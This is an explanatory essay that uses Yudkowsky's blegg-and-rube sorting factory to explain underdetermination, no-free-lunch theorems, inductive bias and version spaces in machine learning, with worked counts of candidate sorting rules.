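# Sorting objects by a hidden rule: what a factory thought experiment shows about inductive bias

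## The sorting factory: the story, its original point and the learning problem in it

The sorting factory is a thought experiment about how people categorize things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, published it in February 2008 in a short essay, *Disguised Queries*. A new worker stands at a conveyor belt and sorts unfamiliar objects into two bins. Nobody tells the worker what the bins are for, and soon an object arrives that the instructions do not cover.

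Yudkowsky wrote the story to make a point about words, but it also contains the basic problem of machine learning. A learner, whether a person or a program, sees a limited number of objects that someone else has sorted, and then has to sort the next one without help. Many rules fit these examples but differ on how to sort the next object. Whatever tips the learner towards one of those rules is called *inductive bias*. The factory is useful for studying it because the objects have only a handful of properties, so a reader can work out most cases by hand.

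### The story

On the worker's first day, Susan, the Senior Sorter, explains only that blue egg-shaped objects are "bleggs" and go into the blegg bin, while red cubes are "rubes" and go into the rube bin. After some time at the belt, the worker notices that the two kinds differ in other ways. Bleggs are furry, slightly flexible and opaque, while rubes are smooth, hard and slightly translucent.

Then a purple egg comes down the belt, its colour about halfway between red and blue. By Susan's definition it cannot be a blegg, because it is not blue, and it is not a red cube either. But it is furred, flexible and opaque, and the worker thought of it as an oddly coloured blegg before noticing that it didn't fit the definition. Susan is sure it belongs in the blegg bin. When the worker asks how she knows, she says that it has everything else bleggs have, and that a few colour defects are to be expected.

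The worker asks why there are two bins. Susan gives circular answers, such as that the objects would be all mixed up without sorting. The worker then asks about an imaginary object that fits neither category, an orange, translucent, furred sphere with green tentacles. Susan would take it to the sorting scanner, which tells its user which bin to use. She believes the scanner works by Bayes's Rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, but she does not understand how. She finally mentions that bleggs contain small nuggets of vanadium ore and rubes contain shreds of palladium, and that both metals have industrial uses.

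Susan also undermines the definition of a blegg as an object that contains vanadium, with colour and fur only as clues. About 98% of blue, egg-shaped, furred, flexible, opaque objects contain vanadium, and the other 2% contain palladium. The share with vanadium is 95% among purple bleggs and 92% among hard ones, so a sorter who cares about the metal should worry more about a hard egg than about a purple one.

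The last object in the story is a blue egg that looks ordinary, but the scanner detects palladium in it. It goes into the rube bin because the objects are sorted by metal. But almost all bleggs glow faintly in the dark, almost no rubes do, and blue eggs with palladium glow about as often as blue eggs with vanadium. So anyone guessing whether this object will glow should guess that it will, as with any other blegg.

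By the end the objects have seven properties that matter:

| Property | Typical blegg | Typical rube | How the worker finds out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour | blue | red | Susan's orientation |
| Shape | egg | cube | Susan's orientation |
| Texture | furred | smooth | looking and touching |
| Firmness | flexes slightly | hard | touching |
| Opacity | opaque | slightly translucent | looking |
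| Glow in the dark | almost always | almost never | switching off the lights |
| Metal | vanadium | palladium | the scanner |

### What Yudkowsky concluded from it

Is the blue egg with palladium a blegg or a rube? Yudkowsky's answer is that the question is incomplete. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. People care whether something is a blegg because the answer lets them infer something else about it, such as which bin it goes in, which metal it contains or whether it will glow.
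2. For nearly everything on the belt these inferences agree, so the one question "Is it a blegg?" can do the work of all of them.
3. For the blue egg with palladium they disagree. It goes in the rube bin and has a rube's metal, but it will probably glow like a blegg.
4. "Is it a blegg?" therefore has no single answer for this object until the person asking says which of the other questions they mean.
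5. Once somebody has observed every one of the object's properties, there is no other question left for the word to stand in for, and nothing further to find out.

The essay is called "Disguised Queries" because the question "Is it a blegg?" stands in for another question. Yudkowsky adds that "if it weren't standing in for some query, you'd have no reason to care."

The fifth step comes from *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside*, a follow-up he published two days later. Its example is the old dispute over whether a tree makes a sound when it falls in a forest with nobody present. The two parties agree about what happened in the forest but mean different things by "sound". One says yes because the tree makes vibrations in the air, and the other says no because nobody is there to experience hearing it.

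The argument depends mostly on the first premise, which is easy to accept for bleggs because nobody had heard of them before or has feelings about them. The fifth is less secure than it looks, because it holds only if the list of properties is complete. Suppose that one geological process makes the blue eggs and another makes the red cubes, as a reader of these essays once suggested. Then a person who has checked all seven properties and still wonders whether the object is "really" a blegg may be wondering which process produced it, and that question has an answer. Yudkowsky can accommodate this by adding origin to the list of queries, but it still shows that people sometimes feel a question is left over because they have missed a fact.

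In an online discussion of a later variation on the story, one reader made a more practical objection, that the categories people really use are fuzzy. Nobody can say how many coins make a pile or at what exact age a person becomes old, and this does no harm. On this view, the odd objects on the belt are also harmless borderline cases. If the factory needs a procedure, it can give each object points for being blue and for being egg-shaped, and set a threshold score for each bin.

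This is right about piles of coins, and nothing in the story requires sharp edges. But the purple egg still has to go into one bin or the other, and the right threshold depends on how much damage each kind of mistake does. If both kinds do the same damage, ordinary, purple and hard bleggs all belong in the blegg bin, since all of them probably contain vanadium. If a piece of palladium in the blegg bin does 20 times as much damage as a piece of vanadium in the rube bin, an egg should go into the blegg bin only when the odds on vanadium are better than 20 to 1. Ordinary bleggs, at 49 to 1, still go in the blegg bin, but purple ones, at 19 to 1, fall just short. So choosing a threshold for a scoring procedure requires knowing what the sorting is for.

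The blue egg with palladium looks like a typical blegg, but its metal is clearly palladium. It is not a borderline case, because its appearance and its metal each give a clear answer about whether it is a blegg. Those answers conflict, and blurring the edge of the category does not resolve the conflict.

### Two ways to wire the features together

Even when one knows everything about the object, it still feels as if there were something left to settle. Yudkowsky explains this feeling by how a mind might connect the object's properties. *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside* compares two designs from *Neural Categories*, the essay that comes between it and the factory story. Both are small neural networks, sets of simple units that pass activation to one another along connections of different strengths. To keep them small, he leaves out firmness and opacity. That leaves five units, for colour,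 shape, texture, glow and metal, and each can take a positive value (the blegg side) or a negative one (the rube side).

In Network 1, ten connections link every unit directly to every other. Hebb's Rule strengthens the connection between two units when they are often active together. Suppose the network has learned from many ordinary bleggs and rubes, and then receives a furred, reddish-purple egg whose glow and metal nobody has tested. The colour pushes the glow and metal units somewhat towards the rube side, while the shape and texture push them towards the blegg side. Activation travels back and forth until the network settles, with both glow and vanadium strongly positive. The network has in effect classified the egg as a blegg, although no unit stands for "blegg".

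Network 2 has a sixth unit in the middle, and the other five connect only to it. The observed properties push this central unit towards blegg or rube, and it then sets the values of the unobserved properties. A prediction takes one pass inwards and one pass outwards.

Network 2 needs n connections for n properties, while the fully connected Network 1 needs n(n − 1)/2. For 20 properties, that is 20 connections versus 190. Network 1 can also oscillate instead of settling, and it is prone to counting the same evidence twice. A higher estimated likelihood that the object glows raises the estimated likelihood that it contains vanadium, which in turn raises the likelihood that it glows.

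Network 1's extra connections let it learn exceptions. Suppose red objects never glow, but red *furred* objects are like bleggs in every other way. Network 1 can store this easily, with a strong negative connection directly from colour to glow. In Network 2, all the evidence has to pass through the central unit. Once the fur and egg shape have set that unit to "blegg", the network predicts a glow along with the other blegg features. Yudkowsky thinks people have the same weakness. A worker would probably not notice that sea-blue objects never glow if those objects were scattered among a hundred others.

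Some patterns are hard for either network to represent without additional units. For example, sea-blue colour and a round shape might each be strong evidence of vanadium when they occur separately, but a sure sign of palladium when they occur together. The wiring therefore determines, before the first object arrives, which regularities the network will learn readily and which it will miss. Yudkowsky notes this in an aside about machine learning, which is the closest these essays come to discussing inductive bias.

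Once all five properties of the blue egg with palladium are fixed, nothing in Network 1 is left to vary. In Network 2, the central unit can still settle on either category, because the metal favours rube and the other four properties favour blegg. Yudkowsky proposes that the human brain is more like Network 2, and that people are feeling this unsettled central unit when they know Pluto's orbit, shape and mass but still wonder whether it is a planet.

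This is a guess about brains. He runs no experiment to test it and grants that neither network is biologically realistic. If the guess is wrong, the nagging feeling needs another explanation, but the argument about disguised queries is unaffected, because the egg still goes in the rube bin and will probably still glow.

### The story as a learning problem

Yudkowsky used the factory story to make points about argument, not about training machines. *Disguised Queries* is the eighth essay in his series *A Human's Guide to Words*. In his index to the series, *37 Ways That Words Can Be Wrong*, the lesson of the factory is that people ask whether something "is" a member of a category when they cannot name the question they want answered. The example there is a baby boy called Barney. Whether he is a "man" depends on what one wants to know, such as if hemlock would be bad for him or if he would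 make a good husband. *Disguised Queries* itself ends with people who consult a dictionary to find out whether atheism is a religion.

The machine-learning reading came later, though one entry in the index comes close to it. Suppose the last 11 eggs drawn from a barrel were blue and the last 8 cubes were red. A person who reaches in, feels an egg shape and thinks "a blegg" has predicted that it is blue, and the word makes it easy to overlook that the prediction could be wrong. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, later used the objects in a talk about what he calls model splintering, which is what happens to a concept when a more detailed picture of the world replaces the one in which people defined it. His slide shows a red, dark, furred egg containing vanadium, with a question mark over whether it is a blegg or a rube.

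The story becomes a proper learning problem if Susan skips the orientation lecture. The new worker gets no definitions and only watches her sort for a morning. Each thing on the belt is an *object*. A property the worker can observe, such as colour or texture, is a *feature*. The name of the bin Susan chooses is the object's *label*, and the morning's objects with their labels make up the *training set*. In the afternoon Susan goes home, and the worker has to carry on sorting alone.

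To do that, the worker needs a *rule* that assigns every possible object, including those not yet seen, to one bin or the other. If objects have five visible features, and +1 stands for the value typical of bleggs and −1 for the value typical of rubes, then each object is a list of five numbers. In the order colour, shape, texture, firmness, opacity, an ordinary blegg is (+1, +1, +1, +1, +1) and an ordinary rube is (−1, −1, −1, −1, −1). A rule is a function *f* that takes any such list and returns "blegg" or "rube". It is *consistent* with the training set if *f*(*x*) = *y* for every object *x* that Susan labelled *y*. The rule's *generalisation* is how it sorts objects outside the training set. This is the part that matters, because Susan has already labelled the other objects.

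If the morning brought only ordinary bleggs and ordinary rubes, many rules fit every label, including "blue things are bleggs", "furred things are bleggs" and "anything with at least three of the five blegg features is a blegg". Then a red, furred, flexible, opaque egg arrives, (−1, +1, +1, +1, +1). It is a rube under the colour rule but a blegg under the other two, and the worker cannot tell from the morning's examples which rule is right.

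A single odd object in the morning would have helped. When Susan drops the purple egg into the blegg bin, she gives a labelled example that excludes any rule that requires bleggs to be blue, including the definition in her own orientation lecture.

The worker is ignorant of three different things, and can learn one without learning the others.

Susan can state a version of the rule she follows, but that version doesn't cover purple eggs, even though she has a way of sorting them. A worker who watched her sort enough odd objects could learn to predict her choices very well without hearing her explain them.

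There is the metal, which is a fact about each particular object. Copying Susan perfectly does not reveal it. Of 1,000 ordinary-looking bleggs about 20 contain palladium, and by the features in the training set those 20 look just like the other 980. The worker would need the scanner, or a hammer. (What happens to a learner whose labels follow the appearance and not the metal is a large subject of its own.)

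The worker could cut open every object on the belt and still not know the purpose of the sorting, because the purpose is not a fact about the objects. A second factory might make night-lights and want the objects that glow, whatever metal they contain. A sorter like Susan, working there by sight, could make exactly the same choices all morning, because bleggs glow and rubes do not, and her worker would end up with exactly the same training set. But the metal factory wants the blue egg that contains palladium put with the rubes, while the night-light factory wants it put with the bleggs. So the *intended category*, the one that the people who set up the sorting want to pick out, differs between the factories even though every label is the same.

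Percentages do not resolve the worker's difficulty. If Susan's figures describe eggs with a single defect, a purple egg contains vanadium 95% of the time and a hard one 92%, but she has given no figure for an egg that is both, and her figures are consistent with very different answers. If colour and firmness vary independently among eggs with the same metal, each defect lowers the odds of vanadium by its own factor. Purple lowers them from 49 to 1, the odds for an egg with no defects, to 19 to 1, and hardness lowers them from 49 to 1 to 11.5 to 1. Both together give 49 × (19/49) × (11.5/49), or about 4.5 to 1, a probability of roughly 82%. But if a harmless dye turns some eggs purple and also stiffens them, the combination may be no worse than either defect alone. It is also possible that all the purple, hard eggs come from one bad seam and contain only palladium.

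## Why examples alone do not fix the rule

Susan's percentages do not settle the case of the purple, hard egg because several accounts of the objects fit them equally well. Likewise, several sorting rules can fit the same examples but disagree about the next object. This is called *underdetermination*, and the factory is small enough that we can count the rules exactly.

### Counting the rules

The five visible features have two possible values each, so there are 2^5 = 32 kinds of object. A rule assigns each kind to one of two bins, so there are 2^32 possible rules, or about 4.3 billion.

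Suppose the worker saw only perfect bleggs and perfect rubes in the morning. Susan's labels settle how to sort two of the 32 kinds of object and leave the other 30 open, so 2^30 rules, a little over a billion, fit everything the worker has seen. The red, furred egg from before is one of the 30 unseen kinds. Exactly half of the remaining rules make it a blegg and half make it a rube, because each rule can be paired with another that differs only in how it sorts this kind. The same is true of the other 29 unseen kinds.

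If Susan labels the red egg, she eliminates half of the rules, and each further kind she labels halves the remainder. After 31 kinds, two rules are left, and they differ only on the last kind. So if every rule is possible, the worker can be sure about a kind only after watching Susan sort one.

Most of these rules are absurd. One puts perfect bleggs and hard, smooth, translucent blue cubes in the blegg bin, and everything else in the rube bin. No worker would think of this rule, but it matches the morning's labels exactly as well as "blue things are bleggs" does, so something other than the examples must make it absurd.

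### More of the same objects

A million more perfect bleggs and rubes would not rule out any of the 2^30 rules, because every rule already sorts such objects correctly. Underdetermination therefore differs from the more familiar problems of noisy labels and too few examples.

Suppose Susan is tired and puts one object in 50 into the wrong bin. If the only ordinary blegg a worker has seen went into the rube bin, the worker may conclude that ordinary bleggs belong there. After seeing 1,000 ordinary bleggs, with about 980 going into the blegg bin, the worker will have no doubt where they belong. Repeated examples can correct for this noise, but they don't resolve underdetermination, where more than one rule fits the examples even if every label is correct.

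A shortage of examples is a different problem again. If all 32 kinds of object were equally common on a belt, a worker who had seen only five objects would know very little but could simply wait. On average, every kind would have turned up at least once after about 130 objects. On a belt where the blegg features always come together, waiting does not help, because more examples are useful only if they add variety. Real belts can fall between these two cases. If one object in 10,000 has mixed features, a million objects will include about 100 mixed ones, and their labels will eliminate many rules.

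The worker can also hold a wrong rule for years without anyone noticing, because as long as the belt carries only perfect bleggs and rubes, all 2^30 rules sort them correctly.

### How the number grows

Yudkowsky does a similar count in his essay *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*. His example, adapted from Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning*, is learning which days are good for tennis. The sky can be sunny, cloudy or rainy, and temperature, humidity and wind have two values each, so there are 24 kinds of day. A rule (he says "concept") is any set of those kinds, so there are 2^24, or 16,777,216, possible rules.

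| What describes an object | Kinds | Rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky's four attributes of a day | 24 | about 16.8 million |
| The factory's five two-valued features | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| The same five, with purple as a third colour | 48 | about 281 trillion |
| Ten two-valued features | 1,024 | a number with 309 digits |
| Forty two-valued features | about 1.1 trillion | 2^(2^40), a number with about 331 billion digits |

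Each new two-valued feature doubles the number of kinds of object and squares the number of possible rules. Five bytes are enough to describe an object with forty such features, but a learner that treated every rule as possible would have to see an example of each of the more than a trillion kinds before it could be certain of the rule.

The usual solution is to consider fewer rules. In the tennis example, Yudkowsky describes a learner that can only use templates, which either require a particular value of an attribute or leave it open, such as "warm and humid, with any sky and any wind". There are 108 of these, or 109 with the rule that no day is good. For forty binary features, he calculates that 64 examples could be enough to find the right template, provided that each example eliminates about half of those remaining. But the learner can never learn "sunny or warm", because no template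 expresses it. He argues that learning "doesn't just rely on inductive bias, it is nearly all inductive bias". In the tennis example, restricting the learner to templates excludes 16,777,107 rules before the first example, and the examples only narrow down the remaining 109.

The same restriction makes a visible difference in the factory. There are 244 templates for "blegg", and 31 of them fit a morning of perfect bleggs and rubes. Show them a blue object that is otherwise a perfect rube, and 30 of the 31 make it a rube. The full set of 2^30 rules was split evenly on that object, so the worker now has a firm prediction, and it comes entirely from the format. Had the worker written templates for "rube" instead, the 31 survivors would have split 16 to 15 in favour of blegg. (The templates also cannot express "at least three of the five blegg features", which may well be what Susan goes by.)

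### The no-free-lunch theorems

The general version of the count takes only a few lines. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, state it for any finite set of inputs and labels. Suppose there are *n* possible inputs and *k* possible labels, and a learner has seen the correct labels of *m* different inputs. Then:

- exactly k^(n−m) rules fit the examples;
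- for any unseen input and any label, exactly k^(n−m−1) of those rules give that input that label.

To prove this, we can write a rule as a list of *n* labels, one for each possible input. The examples fix *m* of the labels. Each of the other *n* − *m* can take any of *k* values, so k^(n−m) lists fit the examples. Fixing the label of one unseen input leaves *n* − *m* − 1 free, so each possible label for that input appears in k^(n−m−1) of those lists. In the factory, *n* is 32, *k* is 2 and *m* is 2, so 2^30 rules fit the examples. Of these, 2^29 put the red egg in one bin and 2^29 put it in the other. Repeated examples make no difference because *m* counts only different inputs.

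A method that uses only the training examples gives the same answer whichever of the rules that fit them is true, because the examples are the same in every case. With two labels, its answer for an unseen kind is therefore right under only half of those rules, however sophisticated the method is. Results of this type are called *no-free-lunch theorems*. They imply that a learner that beats chance under some rules does worse than chance under others.

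Ebtekar and his co-authors show that two standard statistical approaches have this problem. If a Bayesian starts with all 2^32 rules equally probable, the 2^30 that fit the morning's examples are still equally probable, and the odds for the red egg are still fifty-fifty. In the second approach, the worker picks one of the remaining rules at random and tests it on new objects, say ten unseen kinds. A random rule has one chance in 1,024 of passing, so the worker may have to try many before one passes. That rule is still no better than a coin toss on the other 20 kinds, however impressive its test result looks.

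The Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote in 1739–40 that however often people have seen two things occur together, they have no reason to infer anything about objects they have not yet experienced. *No Free Lunch Theorems*, an online overview, traces this idea through three increasingly rigorous results in computer science, by Mitchell in 1980, Cullen Schaffer in 1994 and David Wolpert in 1996. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) recounts Mitchell's proof that a learner without biases cannot do better than memorising its examples.

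Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, compared pairs of learning methods by their errors on inputs outside the training set. Loosely speaking, for any two methods there are "as many" rules under which the first does better as rules under which the second does. He applied this to cross-validation, the standard procedure of holding back some of the labelled examples, trying several methods on them and keeping the one that does best. *Anti*-cross-validation keeps the one that does worst, and by Wolpert's count it wins as often as cross-validation. He later admitted, in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), that it is difficult to produce a rule under which anti-cross-validation wins.

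### Can earlier problems supply the missing reason?

One possible answer is that people have sorted things before. If colour was the rule in nine earlier factories, the worker seems to have reason to try colour first in the tenth.

Ebtekar and his co-authors prove that the same count applies here, even if the worker learned the complete rule in each earlier factory. If a factory's number is the input and its whole rule is a single label, the worker has seen nine labelled inputs and has to predict the label of the tenth. This is an ordinary learning problem with 2^32 possible labels, so the earlier theorem applies unchanged. Each of the 4.3 billion possible rules for the tenth factory is compatible with the record of the first nine, and nothing in that record by itself favours "blue things are bleggs" over the most absurd alternative.

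The same point applies to evolution, where one might look for a bias that nobody had to choose. Imagine an infinite population of creatures, each wired to compute some function from the numbers 0–18 to the same numbers. Each day the creatures receive one number, and only those that return it unchanged survive. After days with 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors return those three numbers correctly. If the original population contained every function equally often, one in 19 of them will survive a new number on the fourth day, as expected by chance. Selection on the first three numbers has not improved the odds on a new one. It could have improved those odds if the original population had contained more of some functions than of others.

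A worker who assumes that factories resemble each other can still learn a lot from nine of them, and the assumption may well be true. The corollary only means that the nine factories cannot be the ultimate reason for making it. Hume made the same objection to people who defend induction by pointing to its past success. They assume that the future will resemble the past, which is what they set out to show. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) finds this regress in statistics too, where somebody also has to choose the procedure for deciding whether a framework is adequate.

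### Do all rules count equally?

People often summarise all this as "no bias, no generalisation". Written out for the factory, the argument goes:

1. The examples leave many rules standing, and on every unseen kind those rules divide evenly between the bins.
2. The examples do not favour any of the surviving rules, since each of them gives every example its label.
3. So a worker who has only the examples to go on should treat the surviving rules as equally likely.
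4. Such a worker can do no better than a coin toss on unseen kinds.
5. A worker who reliably does better must therefore be relying on something besides the examples, namely a bias.

The even split follows from arithmetic if every assignment of kinds to bins counts as a possible rule. Ruling out some assignments in advance doesn't avoid the conclusion, because a worker who does so already has a bias. The third premise is the disputed one, because it treats having no reason to prefer any rule as grounds for giving all rules equal weight.

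Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, argue that equal weights are not neutral. Giving all 2^32 rules the same probability amounts to assuming that somebody chose the bin for each kind by tossing a coin. Such a factory has no pattern for any method to find. Whether the worker can learn also depends on which possibilities get equal weight. Suppose the worker gives equal weight to every possible number of blegg kinds, from 0 to 32, and then splits that weight equally among the rules with that number. If Susan has put nine kinds in the blegg bin and one in the rube bin, the probability that the next new kind is a blegg is 10/12. This worker learns from experience and could also claim to be even-handed.

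I think this objection succeeds, but it does less damage than it seems to.

This conclusion holds even if the rules are not weighted equally. Whatever the worker guesses about the 30 unseen kinds, one of the surviving rules makes every guess wrong, and under that rule a worker with different habits would have got all 30 right. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that any method that works from data alone fails in some situation where another such method would succeed. So every learner that generalises has a bias. Only Wolpert's much stronger claim, that no bias is better than any other, requires equal weights.

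A more optimistic reply is that real problems are nothing like a random draw from all possible rules. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure this by compression. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs them. For a random string, the chance that this program is even 20 bits shorter than the string is less than one in 500,000. The researchers used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets, including tables and collections of photographs. The labels for the photographs and for most of the tables shrank far below their original size, even after counting the space needed for the network itself, which would almost never happen with random labels.

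Wilson (2025) notes in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that engineers used to read the no-free-lunch theorems as advice to build a special learner for each kind of problem, but the field has moved towards using one type of network, the transformer, for nearly everything. He explains this by arguing that both the networks and naturally occurring data lean towards low complexity. Wilson is also one of Goldblum's co-authors, so this is not independent support.

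This is good evidence that the real world is unlike the coin-tossing factory. But both papers acknowledge that a bias is necessary. Goldblum and colleagues prove their own no-free-lunch theorem, which shows that no classifier of limited size does appreciably better than guessing on a large enough set of random labels. Wilson writes that good generalisation requires a prior bias towards certain solutions, even in a learner that excludes none. In the factory, assuming that the rule has structure eliminates almost all the candidates, because almost all of them can be stated only by listing kinds. But it leaves "blue", "furred" and "at least three of the five", which are all short and still sort mixed objects differently.

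In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2023), Wolpert further answers that saying some rules are more probable than others does not help until one says which, and that "as many" ways of weighting the rules favour method A as favour method B. He adds that he never assumed the world weights them equally, and uses equal weights only as a mathematical tool. Sterkenburg and Grünwald had already objected that the argument about weightings repeats the problem one level up, since it counts all *weightings* equally. They seem right about that, but Wolpert's demand that people name the structure they rely on is fair. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) meets it openly by giving simpler rules more weight, and some methods then perform better than others on average.

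Sterkenburg and Grünwald's own solution is to judge a method relative to a set of candidate rules, which they call a model, rather than in itself. Many standard methods take both data and a model as inputs. One such method picks the candidate with the fewest errors on the training examples. If there are *F* candidates and *N* examples, drawn independently from the same source, its expected error on further objects from that source exceeds the best candidate's by at most √(ln *F* / 2*N*). The opposite method, which picks the candidate with the most errors, has an expected error within the same margin of the worst candidate's. There is therefore an excellent reason, relative to a given model, to prefer the method that picks the candidate with the fewest errors.

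With all 2^32 factory rules as candidates and a million examples, the bound is about 0.33 percentage points. This is consistent with 2^30 rules still fitting a million perfect bleggs and rubes, because the bound applies to objects that arrive on the belt in the same proportions as before. A red, furred egg that never comes down the belt contributes nothing to the error, even if a rule missorts it.

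With forty features, the same formula gives the full set of rules an error bound of about 617, which is useless because the error cannot exceed 1. The learner has to start from a much smaller set, and the guarantee does not determine which one. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a function on the numbers 0–18, calculated with remainders after division by 19, that returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. One set of 361 candidates contains all the straight lines, and the only one that fits returns 0 for 0. Another set of 361 contains the cubics that begin *x*³ − 4*x*², and the only one that fits returns 9 for 0. The sets are the same size, so the formula gives them the same guarantee. Almost everyone prefers the straight line, but that preference does not come from the three data points or the formula.

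Sterkenburg and Grünwald grant that a justification relative to a model leaves open why anyone should trust the model, and they think that question leads back to Hume. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) likewise holds that no model has an absolute justification. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also grant that their solution fits deep learning badly. A large neural network can represent almost any rule, so its list of candidate rules reveals very little about its bias. The rule it learns, out of the many that fit the examples, depends on how the training procedure searches among them.

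## Inductive bias: what the learner adds to the examples

A learner's bias can lie in which rules it can represent or in how it chooses among them. Tom Mitchell, whose textbook supplied the tennis example, gave the standard definition in 1980, calling a bias "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. Gordon and DesJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, quote this wording and broaden it to include anything that influences which rule a learner ends up with.

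### Bias as a missing premise

Mitchell's textbook of 1997 has a more exact version. Its second chapter, *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, treats each classification as the conclusion of an argument. The premises are the labelled examples *D* and the description of a new object *x*. The label usually doesn't follow from these premises alone. The learner's inductive bias is any minimal set of extra assumptions *B* that makes it follow:

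*B*, *D* and *x* together prove *L*(*x*, *D*),

where *L*(*x*, *D*) is the label that learner *L* gives to *x* after seeing *D*. The same *B* has to work for every new object, whatever rule Susan is following and whichever examples she happens to sort.

Suppose a worker has watched Susan sort a perfect blegg, a perfect rube, and a red object with four blegg features, which she put in the blegg bin. Next comes a blue object that is otherwise a perfect rube, and the worker puts it in the rube bin. The three examples don't prove that this is right. But suppose the worker assumes that there is a fixed list of required features, and that a blegg is anything that has them all. Then there is a proof:

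1. The perfect blegg has no rube features, so no rube feature is on the list.
2. The red object is a blegg, so blue is not on the list either.
3. The perfect rube is not a blegg, so the list is not empty. At least one of egg shape, fur, flexibility and opacity must be on it.
4. The new object has none of those four, so it is a rube.

The worker need not be aware of this assumption. Mitchell remarks that a program's bias is only implicit in its code and is, in a sense, something an observer attributes to it. The bias is what the observer would have to assume, along with the examples, for the program's guesses to follow logically.

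Writing the assumption down lets other people ask whether it is true. Russell, in *Preliminary Steps Toward the Automation of Induction* (1986), complained that the restrictions in learners like Mitchell's amounted to a factual claim about the world that nobody had spelled out or given a reason to believe. He imagines a traveller who meets her first Italian, hears him speak Italian, and concludes that all Italians do. She also learns that his name is Giuseppe, but she does not conclude that all Italians are called Giuseppe. She has one example in each case. She draws only the first conclusion because she already knows that people in one country mostly share a language but have many different names, and she can have evidence for that from other countries.

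### Other things called bias

In statistics, a method's bias at a point *x* is the true value *f*(*x*) minus the average of the method's predictions there over many possible data sets. Unlike inductive bias, statistical bias depends on what the truth is. Griffiths illustrates the difference in *Bayesian models as tools for exploring inductive biases* with three methods of fitting a curve to ten noisy points. The first always draws the best-fitting straight line, the second the best-fitting quadratic, and the third the best-fitting polynomial of degree eight.

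He ran each method on 100 samples from a true curve that was quadratic. The straight lines were far from the true curve on average, so that method had high statistical bias. The eighth-degree curves were close on average but varied greatly from one sample to the next, while the quadratics were close on average and varied much less. If the true curve had been a straight line, the straight-line method would have had low statistical bias, but its inductive bias would have been the same, because it draws a straight line whatever the true curve is.

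The term *inductive bias* does not imply a fault. LessWrong Wiki's *Inductive bias* gives the expectation that the sun will rise tomorrow as an example. This is unlike a *cognitive bias*, which is a systematic error in human judgement, such as overrating the danger of flying after news of a crash, or social prejudice, which is an unfair attitude to people because of the group they belong to. An inductive bias can still produce errors or unfair decisions, depending on the bias and where it is used.

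### The rules still standing

Mitchell uses the term *version space* for the set of rules that a learner can represent and that fit all the examples so far. In principle, it is easy to find by listing every rule the learner can represent and crossing out each one that gets an example wrong.

In the factory, let the worker consider only the 244 templates from before, each of which is a list of required features. (Each of the five features has three options, the blegg value, the rube value or either, which makes 3^5 = 243 rules, and one more rule says that nothing is a blegg.)

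A perfect blegg eliminates the rule that nothing is a blegg and every rule that requires a rube feature. That leaves 32 rules, one for each subset of the five blegg features. A perfect rube then eliminates the rule that requires nothing, since that rule would classify the rube as a blegg. The version space now has 31 rules, from the strictest, which requires all five blegg features, to the five loosest, which require one each.

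Now a red object arrives that is otherwise a blegg. The 16 rules that require blue make it a rube, and the other 15 make it a blegg. What the worker does with this split is a further choice. Mitchell's chapter compares several learners, and on this belt they behave as follows:

- A *rote learner* only looks up objects it has seen before. It has no inductive bias, and it declines to sort any of the 30 mixed kinds.
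- *Candidate elimination*, in the version Mitchell analyses, answers only if all surviving rules agree. Its bias is the assumption that the true rule is one of the 244. Here it also declines all 30 mixed kinds, because every one of them divides the 31 rules. Once Susan labels the red object a blegg, it can sort the blue near-rube by the proof above.
- *Find-S* adopts the strictest surviving rule. It puts all 30 mixed kinds in the rube bin, because it also assumes that anything it has no proof of being a blegg is a rube.

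A worker who must choose a bin can also follow the majority of the surviving rules. If all 244 rules were equally likely at the start, the probability that an object is a blegg is the share of surviving rules that classify it as a blegg. For the red object, that share is 15/31, or 48%, so the worker puts it in the rube bin.

### The same examples, a different verdict

Giving every rule an equal vote is also a choice. A worker who expects the factory's rule to be short might instead halve a rule's weight for each feature it requires. A rule with one requirement then has a weight of 1/2, and the rule with all five has a weight of 1/32. The weights of the 31 surviving rules add up to 1.5^5 − 1, or about 6.59, and those of the 15 that do not mention colour add up to 1.5^4 − 1, or about 4.06. The vote for "blegg" therefore rises to 62%, and the red object goes into the other bin.

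| Blegg features the object has | Vote for "blegg", equal weights | Vote for "blegg", short rules favoured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 48% | 62% |
| 3 | 23% | 36% |
| 2 | 10% | 19% |
| 1 | 3% | 8% |

The two workers saw the same examples and considered the same 244 rules, but even a weak preference for short rules is enough to make them sort the red object differently. Reducing a rule's weight by 8% for each feature it requires puts the object in the blegg bin.

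The worker who favours short rules ends up calling an object a blegg if it has at least four of the five features. That rule is not one of the 244. So a vote among rules can produce a rule that is not among them, and the list of rules a learner considers does not always show what it will do.

Limiting the worker to 244 rules is a *restriction bias*, which makes some rules impossible to represent. Halving a rule's weight for each requirement is a *preference bias*, which favours some of the available rules over others. *Decision Tree Learning*, a set of course notes on the textbook's third chapter, also calls them language bias and search bias. Gordon and DesJardins distinguish similarly between representational and procedural bias. Mitchell's deductive definition suits restrictions better than preferences. Assuming that short rules are more likely gives the red object a 62% chance of being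 a blegg but doesn't prove that it is one, so his looser 1980 wording is more useful for preferences.

### When the true rule is not on the list

Suppose Susan goes through the objects with exactly one defect and puts all five kinds in the blegg bin. The red one shows that blue isn't required, the cube shows that an egg shape isn't, and so on. The version space shrinks from 31 rules to 15, then 7, 3 and 1. If the translucent object comes last, the only rule left before it arrives is "opaque things are bleggs", and a worker who trusts the format would be certain of it. The translucent object then eliminates that rule too, so no rule is left.

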